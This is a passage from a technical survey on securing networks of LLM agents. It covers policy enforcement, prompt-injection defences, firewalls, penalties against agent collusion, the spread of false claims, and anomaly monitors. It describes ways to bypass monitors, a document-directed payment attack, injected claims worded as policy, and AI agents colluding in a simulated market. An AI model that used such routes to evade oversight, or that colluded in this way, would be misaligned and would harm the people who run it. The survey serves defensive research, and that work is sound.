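*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) presents FORGE, a system that checks agents' actions from outside, without changing the agents. FORGE records every message, tool call and result across all the agents in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which. It then uses rules written in Datalog, a logic language for databases, to decide whether an action may proceed. One rule blocks a message to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it, directly or indirectly. An AI model can translate written company policy into such rules,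 but the translation is not guaranteed to be correct, so people must check it before use.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system of five cooperating agents that look for drug side effects. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before it consulted a government database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

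The researchers also used FORGE to compare FIDES's policy with one of their own, which lets an agent act after reading untrusted text if the user asked for the action and its target comes from an acceptable source. The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o when the user's request was repeated after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
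|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Plus a filter that removes tools the task does not need | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| Plus the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Plus the policy of Palumbo and colleagues | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The comparison tests FIDES's policy without the hidden variables that help FIDES complete tasks. Still, it suggests that a rule about the particular payment interferes with tasks much less than a rule about everything the agent has read. FORGE monitors only the channels that its builders connected to it, so an agent can bypass it by opening a raw network connection.

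### When untrusted data must decide the next step

All these designs have trouble when the right action depends on what an untrusted document contains. "Pay the bill in this file" is a reasonable request, but a system that obeys the file cannot distinguish the biller's account number from a forger's. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems have trouble with such cases, and that CaMeL's threat model excludes payments directed by a document. In one of the reruns, the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file could select any of them, which gave the attacker full control without breaking the design's rules.

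Milder versions are common. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks to plans that the model had fixed before it saw any data. Sometimes the task needed an extra step that the plan didn't allow for. In other cases, an agent could not find the requested data and returned something close, and its parent continued without detecting the substitution. In the purchasing network, a worker might return Thursday's steel price because Friday's was missing, and the network would place the order using Thursday's price.

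A designer can have the planner prepare branches in advance, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) does for agents that operate a computer screen. The contents of a document can then affect whether the agent pays or asks the buyer, but they cannot add a third option. An attacker can still steer the choice, so each branch must be acceptable even when the attacker picks it. If no such set of branches exists, a person has to decide. Company A therefore sends any bill from an unknown firm to the buyer, however the agent reads it.

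### Do tight limits make agents useless?

The figures above support this objection. In a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Isolation can also be slow. A browsing agent in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) that examines page elements one at a time took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for an ordinary agent. The extra cost was only about a quarter of a cent.

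But the loss depends on the model and the job. For the two strongest models in the maintenance benchmark, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL added less than one more point. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), designs that plan before reading have so far worked only where the possible actions are few and well defined. This is true of paying known suppliers but not of open-ended web research. A research agent can read widely if it has no confidential data and cannot make payments.

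Some limits even improve an agent's work. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce an airline's and a retailer's rules on customer-service agents that already had those rules in their prompts. Averaged over three models from late 2025 and early 2026, the share of completed tasks rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent for the retailer. When FORGE blocked an action, it also gave the reason, and the agent could often correct its mistake. Enforcing these rules helped because they described how to do the job properly, whereas a rule against all contact with untrusted text has no such benefit.

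Limits also take up the time of the people who must approve an agent's actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes measuring this as the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k requests for human approval. Company A could use this measure to compare two sets of limits. If one set requires approval for every second invoice, staff will probably start approving without reading.

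### Firewalls between agents with different owners

Company A cannot set the permissions of a supplier's sales agent, and it cannot decide every question in advance if its own agent is to negotiate with that one. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, studied this situation in February 2025 with a travel assistant that books a trip through an outside agent. They put three filters around the assistant, each of them an AI model with specific instructions:

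- The input firewall turns the outside agent's messages into a fixed format of items, prices and dates, and removes the sales talk.
- The data firewall reduces the user's data to what the task needs before the assistant sees it. It never sees the conversation, so the outside agent cannot argue with it.
- The trajectory firewall compares the assistant's decisions with a set of rules and makes it try again if it breaks one.

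An AI model wrote the rules for the data and trajectory firewalls from records of earlier simulated conversations, both honest and hostile. In the tests, the outside agent tried to extract private information under some pretext, such as asking for past purchases to tailor the trip. The unprotected assistant leaked medical data in 70 percent of runs. Telling it to share only what was necessary and checking each request against its plan cut this to 35 percent. With these two firewalls, it leaked no medical data, and the most common remaining leak, of purchase history, occurred in 2 percent of runs. The success rate of attempts to make the assistant delete calendar entries outside the trip fell from 45 percent to zero.

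Persuasion was harder to stop. A pushy outside agent sold the assistant an average of 1.35 unnecessary extras per trip, and all three firewalls together reduced this to 0.4. The study used four invented users and GPT-4o, and another AI model judged the results. Since the firewalls are also AI models, an attacker might fool them too, although the data firewall's isolation makes that difficult. For company A, a data firewall would keep its maximum price from the contact agent, so no supplier could talk the agent into revealing it.

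### Rules with enforced penalties

Firewalls protect one party from another, but they do not help when two agents cooperate against everyone else. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules can prevent this. Two AI agents ran competing firms that sold the same two goods in a simulated market. In each round, the firms chose how much of each good to produce, and total output determined the prices. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could collude if each specialized in one good and left the other to its rival.

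The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs each. The first had no rules. In the second, the agents' prompts banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored the production figures and applied a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm that appeared to collude moved from active to warned, then to fined, and finally to suspended, but it could earn its way back. Fines started at 35 percent of a round's profit and rose to 100 percent.

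Collusion, scored from 0 to 4, averaged 3.10 without rules and 3.02 with the written ban, a difference too small to count as an effect. With enforced penalties, it averaged 1.82. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without rules, 44 percent with the ban and 6 percent with penalties. All six combinations of models colluded less under the penalties, while GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the written ban than without rules.

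The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The program that imposed the fines monitored market concentration and specialization, and the collusion score used the same two measures, so the agents may have partly learned to keep those numbers low. The market was also very simple, with two firms and no messages.

The reasoning behind the penalties applies more widely. If p is the chance that the system catches and punishes collusion, S the resulting loss to the firm, and Δπ the extra profit from colluding, collusion is no longer profitable when p × S ≥ Δπ. Suppose company B gains $2,000 each time its contact agent passes A's prices to a supplier, and an audit catches one leak in five. The penalty would then have to be at least $10,000. It must also fall on company B, since a fine won't deter an agent that was not built to take money into account. The four companies would have to agree by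 contract on who runs the audit and collects the fines, so their network would have a coordinator for that one purpose.

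## Choosing which agents can influence which

Permissions and penalties restrict what an agent may do, but a false belief can still spread among agents that stay within those limits. If one agent at company A records a forged account number, the gateway to the bank may stop the payment while workers and planners at four companies still believe the number is correct. How far the belief spreads depends on which agents read one another's output and how readily they accept it. Tuning the system's dynamics means setting both in advance.

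### When a small fault grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted a model from the study of epidemics to follow one false claim through a network. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, the recovery rate. An agent that does not hold it takes it over from each neighbour that does with probability β, the adoption rate. If sᵢ(t) is the chance that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

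sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product runs over every neighbour j, meaning every agent whose output agent i reads. The term before the plus sign covers the case where agent i already held the claim and kept it. The rest covers the case where agent i did not hold the claim and accepted it from at least one neighbour. The chance that neighbour j fails to pass the claim on is 1 − β sⱼ(t), and the product is the chance that all neighbours fail.

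Early in an outbreak every sᵢ is small. Then 1 − sᵢ is close to 1, the bracket is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' values, and the equation simplifies to

sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ sⱼ(t)

For all agents at once, this becomes s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t), where I is the identity matrix and A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. In a network where information can travel both ways, repeatedly multiplying s by A soon scales it by nearly the same factor each time, λ, which is the largest eigenvalue of A. If every agent exchanges messages with d others, λ equals d. If agents have different numbers of neighbours, λ lies between the average and the largest of those numbers.

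Each round therefore multiplies the fault by 1 − δ + βλ, so a small fault tends to grow when βλ > δ, or equivalently when the spread ratio, R = βλ/δ, exceeds 1. An agent holds the claim for 1/δ rounds on average and passes it to about βλ others in each round, so R is roughly the number of agents that each holder persuades.

### Four ways to connect 24 agents

Suppose that in the purchasing network β is 0.05 and δ is 0.25. An agent then has a 1 in 20 chance per round of accepting a false claim from a neighbour that holds it, and keeps the claim for four rounds on average. These values and everything in the table below are illustrative. The table's last column shows what happens if agents are twice as likely to accept a false claim from one of the four contact agents as from any other neighbour.

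| Who exchanges messages | Links | λ | Growth per round | Spread ratio | Ratio with persuasive contact agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 agents with one another | 276 | 23 | 1.90 | 4.6 | 5.34 |
| All six agents inside each company, and the four contact agents | 66 | 5.79 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.66 |
| Insiders only with their contact agent, and the four contact agents | 26 | 4.19 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.47 |
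| Insiders only with their planner, and the four contact agents | 26 | 3.44 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.27 |

When all 24 agents read one another, better recovery alone cannot stop the growth, because βλ is 1.15 and δ cannot exceed 1. The owners' original network, which has 66 links and shared notes in each company, is just above the threshold. Removing the shared notes brings it below.

The two designs with 26 links differ only in which agent is at the centre of each company. Contact agents already read one another and receive documents from outsiders, so putting them at the centre gives the most exposed agents the most readers. A claim that starts with a contact agent in that design causes up to 40 agent-rounds of false belief, such as ten agents each holding it for four rounds. The figure is 16 with the planner at the centre, and would be 4 for an agent with no links. A fault can still do harm when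 the ratio is below 1. At 0.84, an outbreak takes about 17 rounds to halve, and a payments agent may act on the false number in the meantime.

Every design fails in the last column, where persuasiveness doubles. Such a doubling is plausible, because an attacker who cannot change the links between agents can still raise β by choosing better words. Xie and colleagues injected a false claim into teams built with six common frameworks. When stated plainly, the claim rarely reached the final result, though in the worst case it did so in 46.7 percent of runs. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix, it succeeded in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five frameworks and in 32 to 52 percent in the sixth, CrewAI.

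### How fast claims spread in real teams

The six frameworks represent three layouts. LangChain and MetaGPT pass work down a chain of agents, CrewAI and LangGraph place a manager in the centre, and AutoGen and CAMEL let all agents read a shared conversation. To imitate an ordinary mistake, the researchers put an outdated notice about a moved data source into the instructions of one agent, at the start of the chain or in a similarly prominent position. Every agent adopted it in every run in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2 percent of agents did in LangChain. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

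Xie and colleagues ran a simpler experiment to estimate β and δ, with five agents, five rounds and 20 runs per layout. The "false claim" was a meaningless codeword, and they counted an agent as holding the claim if its output contained the codeword.

| Layout of the five agents | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star around one central agent | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
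| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Chain with occasional links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| All read all | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

These fits put the spread ratio far above the threshold of 1. When all five agents read one another, λ is 4, so βλ is 1.48 and the ratio is about 59. At the same rates, even two agents that read only each other would have a ratio of about 15, so no arrangement of two-way links could bring the ratio below 1.

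Fewer links may also help less than the purchasing example suggests. That example keeps β fixed while the links change, but in the experiment β rose as the links became fewer. The star has 4 links and the full exchange has 10, yet βλ is 1.34 for the star and 1.48 for the full exchange. Perhaps an agent that reads one message gives it more weight than it would give each of four.

These estimates are rough, because the two parameters were fitted to only four averages and repeating a codeword is not the same as believing a claim. But when the researchers fitted the model to logs of their attacks with false claims, β ranged from 0.22 to 0.99 and δ never exceeded 0.02, which means the agents almost never dropped a claim once they had it.

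The method misses how a fault can spread through a one-way chain. The chain's largest eigenvalue, λ, is 0 because λ measures growth through loops and a chain has none. By the threshold test, a fault in the chain should fade, yet 92 percent of the agents ended up with the codeword. The claim can't circulate, but it can reach every agent in one pass down the chain. For one-way links, designers should instead count the agents downstream of each point. Xie and colleagues treat the ratio as a heuristic for early analysis, not a guarantee.

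In the two frameworks with a central manager, errors spread much further from the manager than from a worker. In LangGraph, an error that began with the manager reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7 percent of them. In CrewAI, the figures were 100 and 15.9 percent. This is a reason to put the planner at the centre of the purchasing network, but the planner's sources then deserve the closest checks.

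### Tracing claims through messages

If links alone cannot bring the ratio below 1, a designer has to lower β and raise δ. Xie and colleagues built a program that sits between the agents and does this without changing who can talk to whom:

1. It splits each outgoing message into single claims, such as "the supplier's account number is X".
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The record also shows where each claim came from and which other claims depend on it.
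3. It passes claims that follow from the record, and returns a message that contradicts the record to its sender, with the evidence, for rewriting.
4. It treats the remaining claims as uncertain. Depending on the setting, it labels them and lets them through, verifies only those from influential agents, or verifies all of them.
5. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it removes the contradicted claim and delivers the rest.

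The researchers tested three settings against three other defences, using one framework per layout and three ways of wording the attack.

| Defence | Uninfected results | Results both uninfected and usable | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| A guardrail that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
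| Claim tracing, uncertain claims labelled | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracing, influential agents verified | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracing, everything verified | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

According to the paper's summary, tracing prevented final infection in at least 89 percent of runs, but this refers to averages. In the worst combination, LangGraph under the lightest setting with the claim presented as policy, the figure was only 58.3 percent. The protection depended on blocking contradicted claims. When the researchers left detection on but let those claims through, 3.1 percent of results were uninfected, about as few as with no defence.

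Tracing worked mainly by slowing the spread. In LangGraph, the strictest setting cut β from 0.42 to 0.04, and the share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 80 to 4 percent. But the fitted δ was zero, so the system remained above the threshold, and the run ended before the claim got far. A purchasing network runs for months, which would give a false claim more time to spread. With β at 0.04 and the planner-centred links, its agents would have to drop a false claim within about seven rounds on average to keep the ratio below 1. One way to achieve that is to give supplier records expiry dates and check them afresh before renewal.

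In the tests, the researchers also gave the tracing layer a knowledge base they had built. Company A would need an equivalent, such as its list of approved accounts, because a forged price list alone does not show that the number is false. The attackers in the tests did not adapt their messages to the defence.

### Coordinators and the number of agents

A coordinator that checks everyone's work might catch errors before they spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and layout. All had the same tools and similar computing budgets. The paper's best-known figures are for "error amplification", which was 17.2 for agents working separately, 7.8 for agents debating as peers, 5.1 for a mixture of coordinator and peer exchange, and 4.4 for a team under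 a coordinator.

The paper's 2026 revision defines these figures as extra computational work caused by coordination failures, not as multiples of wrong answers. The researchers estimated this work from execution logs. For failed tasks, the paper puts the ratio of a team to a single agent at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 figure does not measure contagion, because the separate agents exchanged no messages and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. Once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no clear effect of its own on performance.

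Some of the study's results still support checking. Agents under a coordinator omitted needed context in 8.3 percent of cases, against 11.2 percent for debating peers and 24.1 percent for separate agents. Coordination failures occurred in 1.8 percent of cases with a coordinator alone but in 12.4 percent when the agents had both a coordinator and peer links. Overall, though, coordinated teams completed 46.3 percent of tasks and debating peers 47.7 percent, so a coordinator does not clearly make a team better at its work. A single false claim also does the most damage at the coordinator.

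The more useful finding for a designer is that adding agents helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Depending on their layout, teams did 57 to 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate inquiries, and 39 to 70 percent worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Additional agents tended not to help where one agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones exceed that rate on more tasks. If one agent can both read documents and compare quotes well enough, company A can merge the two agents that do those jobs and remove every link between them.

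### What each extra tier loses

Large companies might prefer a hierarchy in which workers report to supervisors and supervisors report to a planner. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, calculated how many of the workers' findings reach the top. If N is the number of findings and k the number of tiers that summarize them, the expected number that survives is

C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^0.66

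C is the chance that a single item survives a summary, and μ is the chance that an agent correctly understands a task handed to it. He estimated C at 0.571 from 16,082 web searches by a research agent, and μ at 0.939 from 1,012 records of agent teams. Each extra tier therefore passes on about 54 percent (C × μ) of what would otherwise get through. Three tiers preserve 29 percent of what a single agent reading everything would, and four preserve 15 percent. The term in N is the same for every arrangement, so giving each agent less to read does not recover the loss.

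A hierarchy protects the agent at the top by reducing how much it reads. If a task produces N findings and the hierarchy has k tiers, the top agent reads only about N^(1/k) items. With 100 findings and a single tier, it reads all 100, and if 2 percent of the items that reach it are wrong, it has a 13 percent chance of seeing no error. With two tiers it reads ten summaries, and the chance rises to 82 percent. A model by He weighs lost findings against errors at the top, and favours two or three tiers for tasks of ordinary size and only a few more for even enormous tasks.

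The calculation assumes that a summary is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. That may hold for random errors, which a supervisor can notice or leave out. It fails for the forged account number, though, which a supervisor would probably copy into its summary because the planner needs it. If a summary is wrong whenever any of its ten findings is wrong, the chance of an error-free planner drops back to 13 percent. A tier therefore adds protection only if its supervisors check what they pass on. The estimate of C may also overstate the loss, because it counts findings that the agent had no reason to keep.

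### Is there an edge of chaos?

In arguing for adaptive defences, Schroeder de Witt supposes that networks of agents may operate near the edge of chaos. The phrase conflates chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow until prediction fails, with criticality, the boundary at which a disturbance on average neither grows nor dies out.

The branching factor k measures criticality. It is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes, and is unrelated to the k that counts tiers. When k is below 1, a cascade contains 1/(1 − k) failures on average, which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When k is exactly 1, the formula no longer applies and cascades come in all sizes, with small ones common and enormous ones rare but not negligible. A spread ratio of 1 marks the same kind of boundary.

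Every network of this kind has such a boundary, so its existence proves little. Self-organized criticality is the stronger claim that a system moves to the boundary without anyone steering it there. The standard example is a sandpile that steepens as grains are added, until slides of every size occur.

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, looked for such patterns in single agents on long tasks. They measured the gap between what each agent appeared to believe about its task and the true state, and defined an error avalanche as an unbroken run of steps in which that gap exceeded a set limit. Errors did cluster, and longer tasks produced larger avalanches. But in a customer-service test, distributions with a bounded tail fitted the avalanche sizes better than the pure power law expected at criticality, and a simple model in which errors tend to persist explained part of the clustering.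 Song and Cai conclude that the evidence does not support a universal or sharply defined critical regime. Because each agent worked alone, the study provides little evidence about networks.

A threshold effect appears in simulated traffic. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) put 22 cars on a circular road 230 metres long and let language models set the target speeds of some of them every half second. Stop-and-go waves formed once the models drove more than about 23 percent of the cars. This threshold was higher with fewer cars on the road, and no waves formed at the lowest density. Adding random noise to ordinary simulated drivers did not reproduce the effect. The waves formed even though the models considered speed, distance and safety in their written reasoning.

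The cars exchanged no messages and affected each other only through the gaps between them, much as the four planners affect each other through the price of steel. Removing every message link between the companies would not stop that kind of feedback, so the interaction graph also needs a node for the market. Spreading the companies' orders over different days might dampen the swings, but nobody has tested this for purchasing agents.

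The teams that Xie and colleagues measured were far above the threshold, and a well-designed network should be well below it, so this evidence does not show that agent networks settle at a critical point. Thresholds have been measured in at least one simulated system, but the edge of chaos is only an analogy for now. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) surveyed control systems that include language models and found that formal proofs of stability are largely missing. They recommend that the model adjust goals and limits slowly, while a conventional controller with proven properties handles the fast decisions.

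### Cascade sizes as a warning

Branching can be useful to an operator even if self-organized criticality is not real. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes designing a company's agents so that k stays below 1 under the worst expected load. It also proposes dividing the network into cells that limit the size of any cascade, and recording how many agents each error reaches. A growing share of large cascades would then raise an alarm even while the average still looked healthy. The paper's three studies examine published failures, available tools and public deployments, and none tests whether this alarm works.

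A simple branching calculation suggests that in a very large network, if k rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of cascades that reach ten or more failures rises from about 1 in 70 to nearly 1 in 5. With the alarm, an operator who sees 20 cascades a month would probably notice this change within a month or two. In the purchasing network, no cascade can reach more than 24 agents, which leaves little room for large cascades, and serious errors may be too rare to reveal a pattern.

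Missed errors also distort the measurement. If the monitor overlooks one agent in the middle of a cascade, it records two small cascades instead of a large one, and the network looks safer than it is. Song and Cai's results are another reason for caution. When they deliberately put an agent under stress, the stress level predicted collapse with a score of 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Stress that arose naturally in the customer-service test scored 0.616, and task difficulty predicted failure about as well.

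In a small network, the operator can estimate k more directly if a tracing layer records where each agent got a claim. The operator can then count how many agents took each false claim from each holder. Twenty traced errors are enough for a usable rough average, but far too few to estimate the shape of the tail of cascade sizes.

### What fewer links cost

The spread model applies equally to true and false claims. Suppose a supplier changes banks, and the buyer at company A confirms the new number and tells one agent. If the correction spreads with the same β and δ as the forgery, it will also die out in a network with a ratio of 0.84. Later corrections also have more to undo. In a test by Xie and colleagues, a correction at the second step came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth came after 3.9.

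Agents with no links did worst in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, completing 37.0 percent of tasks, against 46.6 percent for a single agent. In a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, moderately sparse communication did best because it held back errors and still let useful findings through. The right density of links probably depends on the task, so a designer should measure completed work as well as blocked faults before removing a link.

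In the purchasing network, the ratio was 1.27 with the planner at the centre of each company and contact agents that persuade twice as often. If the contact agents pass news around a ring, so that each exchanges messages with two companies instead of three, the ratio falls to 0.91. But news for the company on the opposite side then takes two steps, and the agent in between may drop or alter it.

Company A can avoid part of this drawback by keeping confirmed facts out of the agents' conversation. When the buyer approves a new account, the gateway can read it from the protected list at the next payment, so no agent has to persuade another. Ordinary claims then travel over few links and go through many checks, while the correction takes effect immediately. This works only inside one company, because B, C and D have no reason to trust A's list and must each phone the supplier.

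## Detecting trouble and adapting while the system runs

The purchasing network's links and limits are based on a guess about how readily its agents accept a false claim. An attacker who finds more persuasive wording can quickly make that guess wrong, so the owners need a way to notice the change and respond while the agents are running.

### A loop of observing, judging, changing and checking

The standard design for such a response is a loop called MAPE-K, short for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge. According to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), Kephart and Chess proposed in 2003 that computer systems should use this loop to configure, repair and protect themselves. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) distinguishes the managed system, which does the work, from the managing system, which adjusts it.

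At company A, one pass through the loop might go like this:

1. Observe. A program counts nine messages this morning about changed bank accounts. The usual number is one a week.
2. Judge. It compares the messages with other records and finds that no supplier has phoned about a change.
3. Change. For two hours, it requires a person's approval before any agent writes an account number to the shared notes.
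4. Check the effect. After an hour it counts again, and also looks at whether ordinary quotes still get through. If they have stalled, it tries a narrower rule.

Designers easily forget the fourth step. Without it, a defence as clumsy as the message rewording in ChatDev could run for weeks before anyone linked it to the poor results.

An attacker who can fool the agents may also be able to fool an AI model that plans the defences. The AAM/5C model therefore uses an ordinary program with fixed rules to validate plans before the system executes them. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) applies a similar split to networks of connected devices. AI agents propose defences from a closed catalogue, a conventional program picks a combination that satisfies hard constraints, and the system enacts only combinations that pass validation. Company A's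 catalogue could be very short (hold a payment, demand approval, pause a link), with no entry that loosens a limit.

### The signals and who can observe them

| Level | A warning sign | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Message content | A price list asks the reader to update bank details | The sender's and the receiver's companies |
| Tool calls | A worker that compares quotes requests a payment | The company that runs the worker |
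| Memory writes | An account number enters the notes without a source | The company that owns the notes |
| Who talks to whom | The contact agents of B and C exchange ten times their usual traffic | B and C only |
| Task results | A supplier complains that an invoice is unpaid | The supplier and its customer, often days later |

Company A can fully observe its own six agents, but all it can see of B's agents is the messages B sends it. The four companies could share alarms without sharing prices, but a compromised company could then send false alarms.

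The usual operating metrics, such as response times and error counts, are little help by themselves. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker can fully compromise an agent while these metrics stay normal, and recommends linking what the model writes to the actions that follow. For example, an agent might report "prices updated" while the log shows that it also changed an account number.

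Good task results don't rule out failures either. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) collected 5,200 runs with five models in which teams of agents worked on escape-room puzzles in small steps with known answers. Depending on the model, 7.7 to 30.4 percent of the failures occurred in puzzles that the team solved anyway.

### Filters, judges and graph-based detectors

A message filter examines one message at a time. It takes little compute and can catch familiar attack wording, but it would miss the planner's routine order to send money to the forged account.

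A model judge is an AI model that reads a message, a stretch of conversation or a whole run and decides whether the agents are still doing what the user asked. It can use the meaning of the text, but it is slow and expensive, and an attacker may be able to fool it too.

Graph-based detectors examine the graph of interactions between agents. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes one that looks for anomalies in single agents, in links and along whole paths, which could reveal collusion that isn't visible in any single message. The detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) scores each agent by how far its messages stray from the theme of the conversation. It could miss a forged account number in a discussion of a supplier's invoices, because the number fits the theme.

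Ma and colleagues compared 25 detection methods on their puzzle runs. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random bad step as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing. With plenty of labelled errors to learn from, a standard statistical method scored 0.88 and a detector built around the links between agents scored 0.83. Model judges given no examples scored 0.54 to 0.60 and cost about a hundred times as much as conventional detectors. All methods did badly on long-range planning errors, averaging 0.51. They also tended to miss an error more often when it began a chain than when the same kind of error occurred on its own, although the error that begins a chain is the one an operator most wants to catch.

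Few companies have thousands of labelled attacks to train a detector on, and training on someone else's may not work. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained five detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another. All scored between 0.47 and 0.52, including one that reached 0.996 when trained on the second benchmark. That detector had apparently learned the stock phrases of each benchmark's attacks. A ready-made judge called AlignmentCheck, which checks whether each action serves the user's request without using the tools' output, scored 0.93 with no training on either benchmark. That score may be too high, because its developer, Meta, had evaluated it on the same benchmark.

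The judges probably did so much better here than on the puzzles because the task was easier. A hijacked agent pursues a goal that the user never set, and a judge can notice this by comparing the agent's action with the user's request. With the puzzles, a judge has to solve the puzzle itself to notice that an answer is wrong.

### CASPIAN: following influence through four channels

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, built a monitor that tracks how strongly agents affect one another, whatever they happen to say. After each turn, it works as follows:

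1. It sorts the logs into four channels: messages, shared memory, tool use and execution. The execution channel holds data on how an agent ran, such as its response time, its errors and the amount of text it processed.
2. For each pair of agents and each channel, it predicts agent j's behaviour from j's own past. It then measures how much of the part it failed to predict agent i's activity can explain. In symbols this is I(uᵢ ; vⱼ | hⱼ), the information that i's activity u gives about j's behaviour v once j's history h is known.
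3. It combines the channels into one table with a row and a column for every agent, and computes the table's two largest singular values, σ₁ and σ₂. These give the strength of the dominant pattern of influence and of the next strongest.
4. It computes the gap g = 1 − σ₂/σ₁. If σ₁ and the sum σ₁ + σ₂ both grow while g shrinks, it begins to watch closely. Busy but healthy teamwork also raises the sum, but in the tests the gap stayed wide.
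5. It raises an alarm at once if the pattern has also shifted abruptly or spread over several channels, and if a chain of strong links could carry the fault. Otherwise it observes a window of 1/g turns, so four turns when g is 0.25. It then raises the alarm if the warning signs held for at least half of the window and at least one shift or spread occurred.
6. It names three agents: the origin, which had the most outgoing influence at the start; the amplifier, which passes on the most relative to what it receives; and the bridge, which both receives and passes on a great deal.

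"Influence" here means one agent's activity helps predict another's. Nobody intervenes to test whether one causes the other, so A's planner could appear to influence B's if both react to the price of steel and A's reacts an hour earlier.

The researchers ran 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in each of four agent frameworks, mostly with GPT-5.4. Some attacks used messages, some used tools and memory, and some used several malicious agents together. The table gives results for AutoGen, the framework in which CASPIAN did best.

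| Monitor | Attacks found at a 5% false-alarm rate | Attacks found within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Message filter (Prompt Guard 2) | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Model judge, one turn at a time | 41.2% | 21.5% |
| Model judge, last ten turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| Model judge, whole run afterwards | 71.3% | not applicable |
| Graph-based detector (BlindGuard) | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |

In MetaGPT, CASPIAN found 72 to 78 percent of attacks, depending on the type. The paper's figures for a fourth framework, LLM Debate, are inconsistent. The comparison with other monitors gives 84.2 percent, but no single attack type exceeds 76.1 percent. The middle column comes from a score computed over the whole run, so it doesn't describe the alarms CASPIAN raised during the run. The last column does, but the 5 percent limit doesn't apply to it.

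CASPIAN correctly identified the origin in 73 to 86 percent of successful attacks. It got all three agents right in only 33 to 51 percent, so an operator can use its answer as a starting point for investigation but should not switch off an agent based on it. It confirmed cascades 1.5 to 2.7 turns after they began. The monitor added 0.08 to 0.29 seconds to turns that took 13 to 30 seconds, and made no extra calls to an AI model.

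The monitor needs logs from all four channels. When given only messages, it found 61.2 percent of attacks instead of 79.0 percent, averaged over all settings. Company A has only messages for everything outside its own systems, so the lower figure better indicates how well it could follow a fault through B. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test the monitor against attackers who adapt to it.

### Why most alarms are false

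Suppose that the purchasing network's agents exchange 12,000 messages a day, of which 12 are malicious. A monitor catches 95 percent of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. (These figures, like the others for this network, are illustrative.)

- True alarms: 0.95 × 12 ≈ 11
- False alarms: 0.01 × 11,988 ≈ 120
- Share of alarms that are real: 11.4 / (11.4 + 119.9) ≈ 8.7 percent

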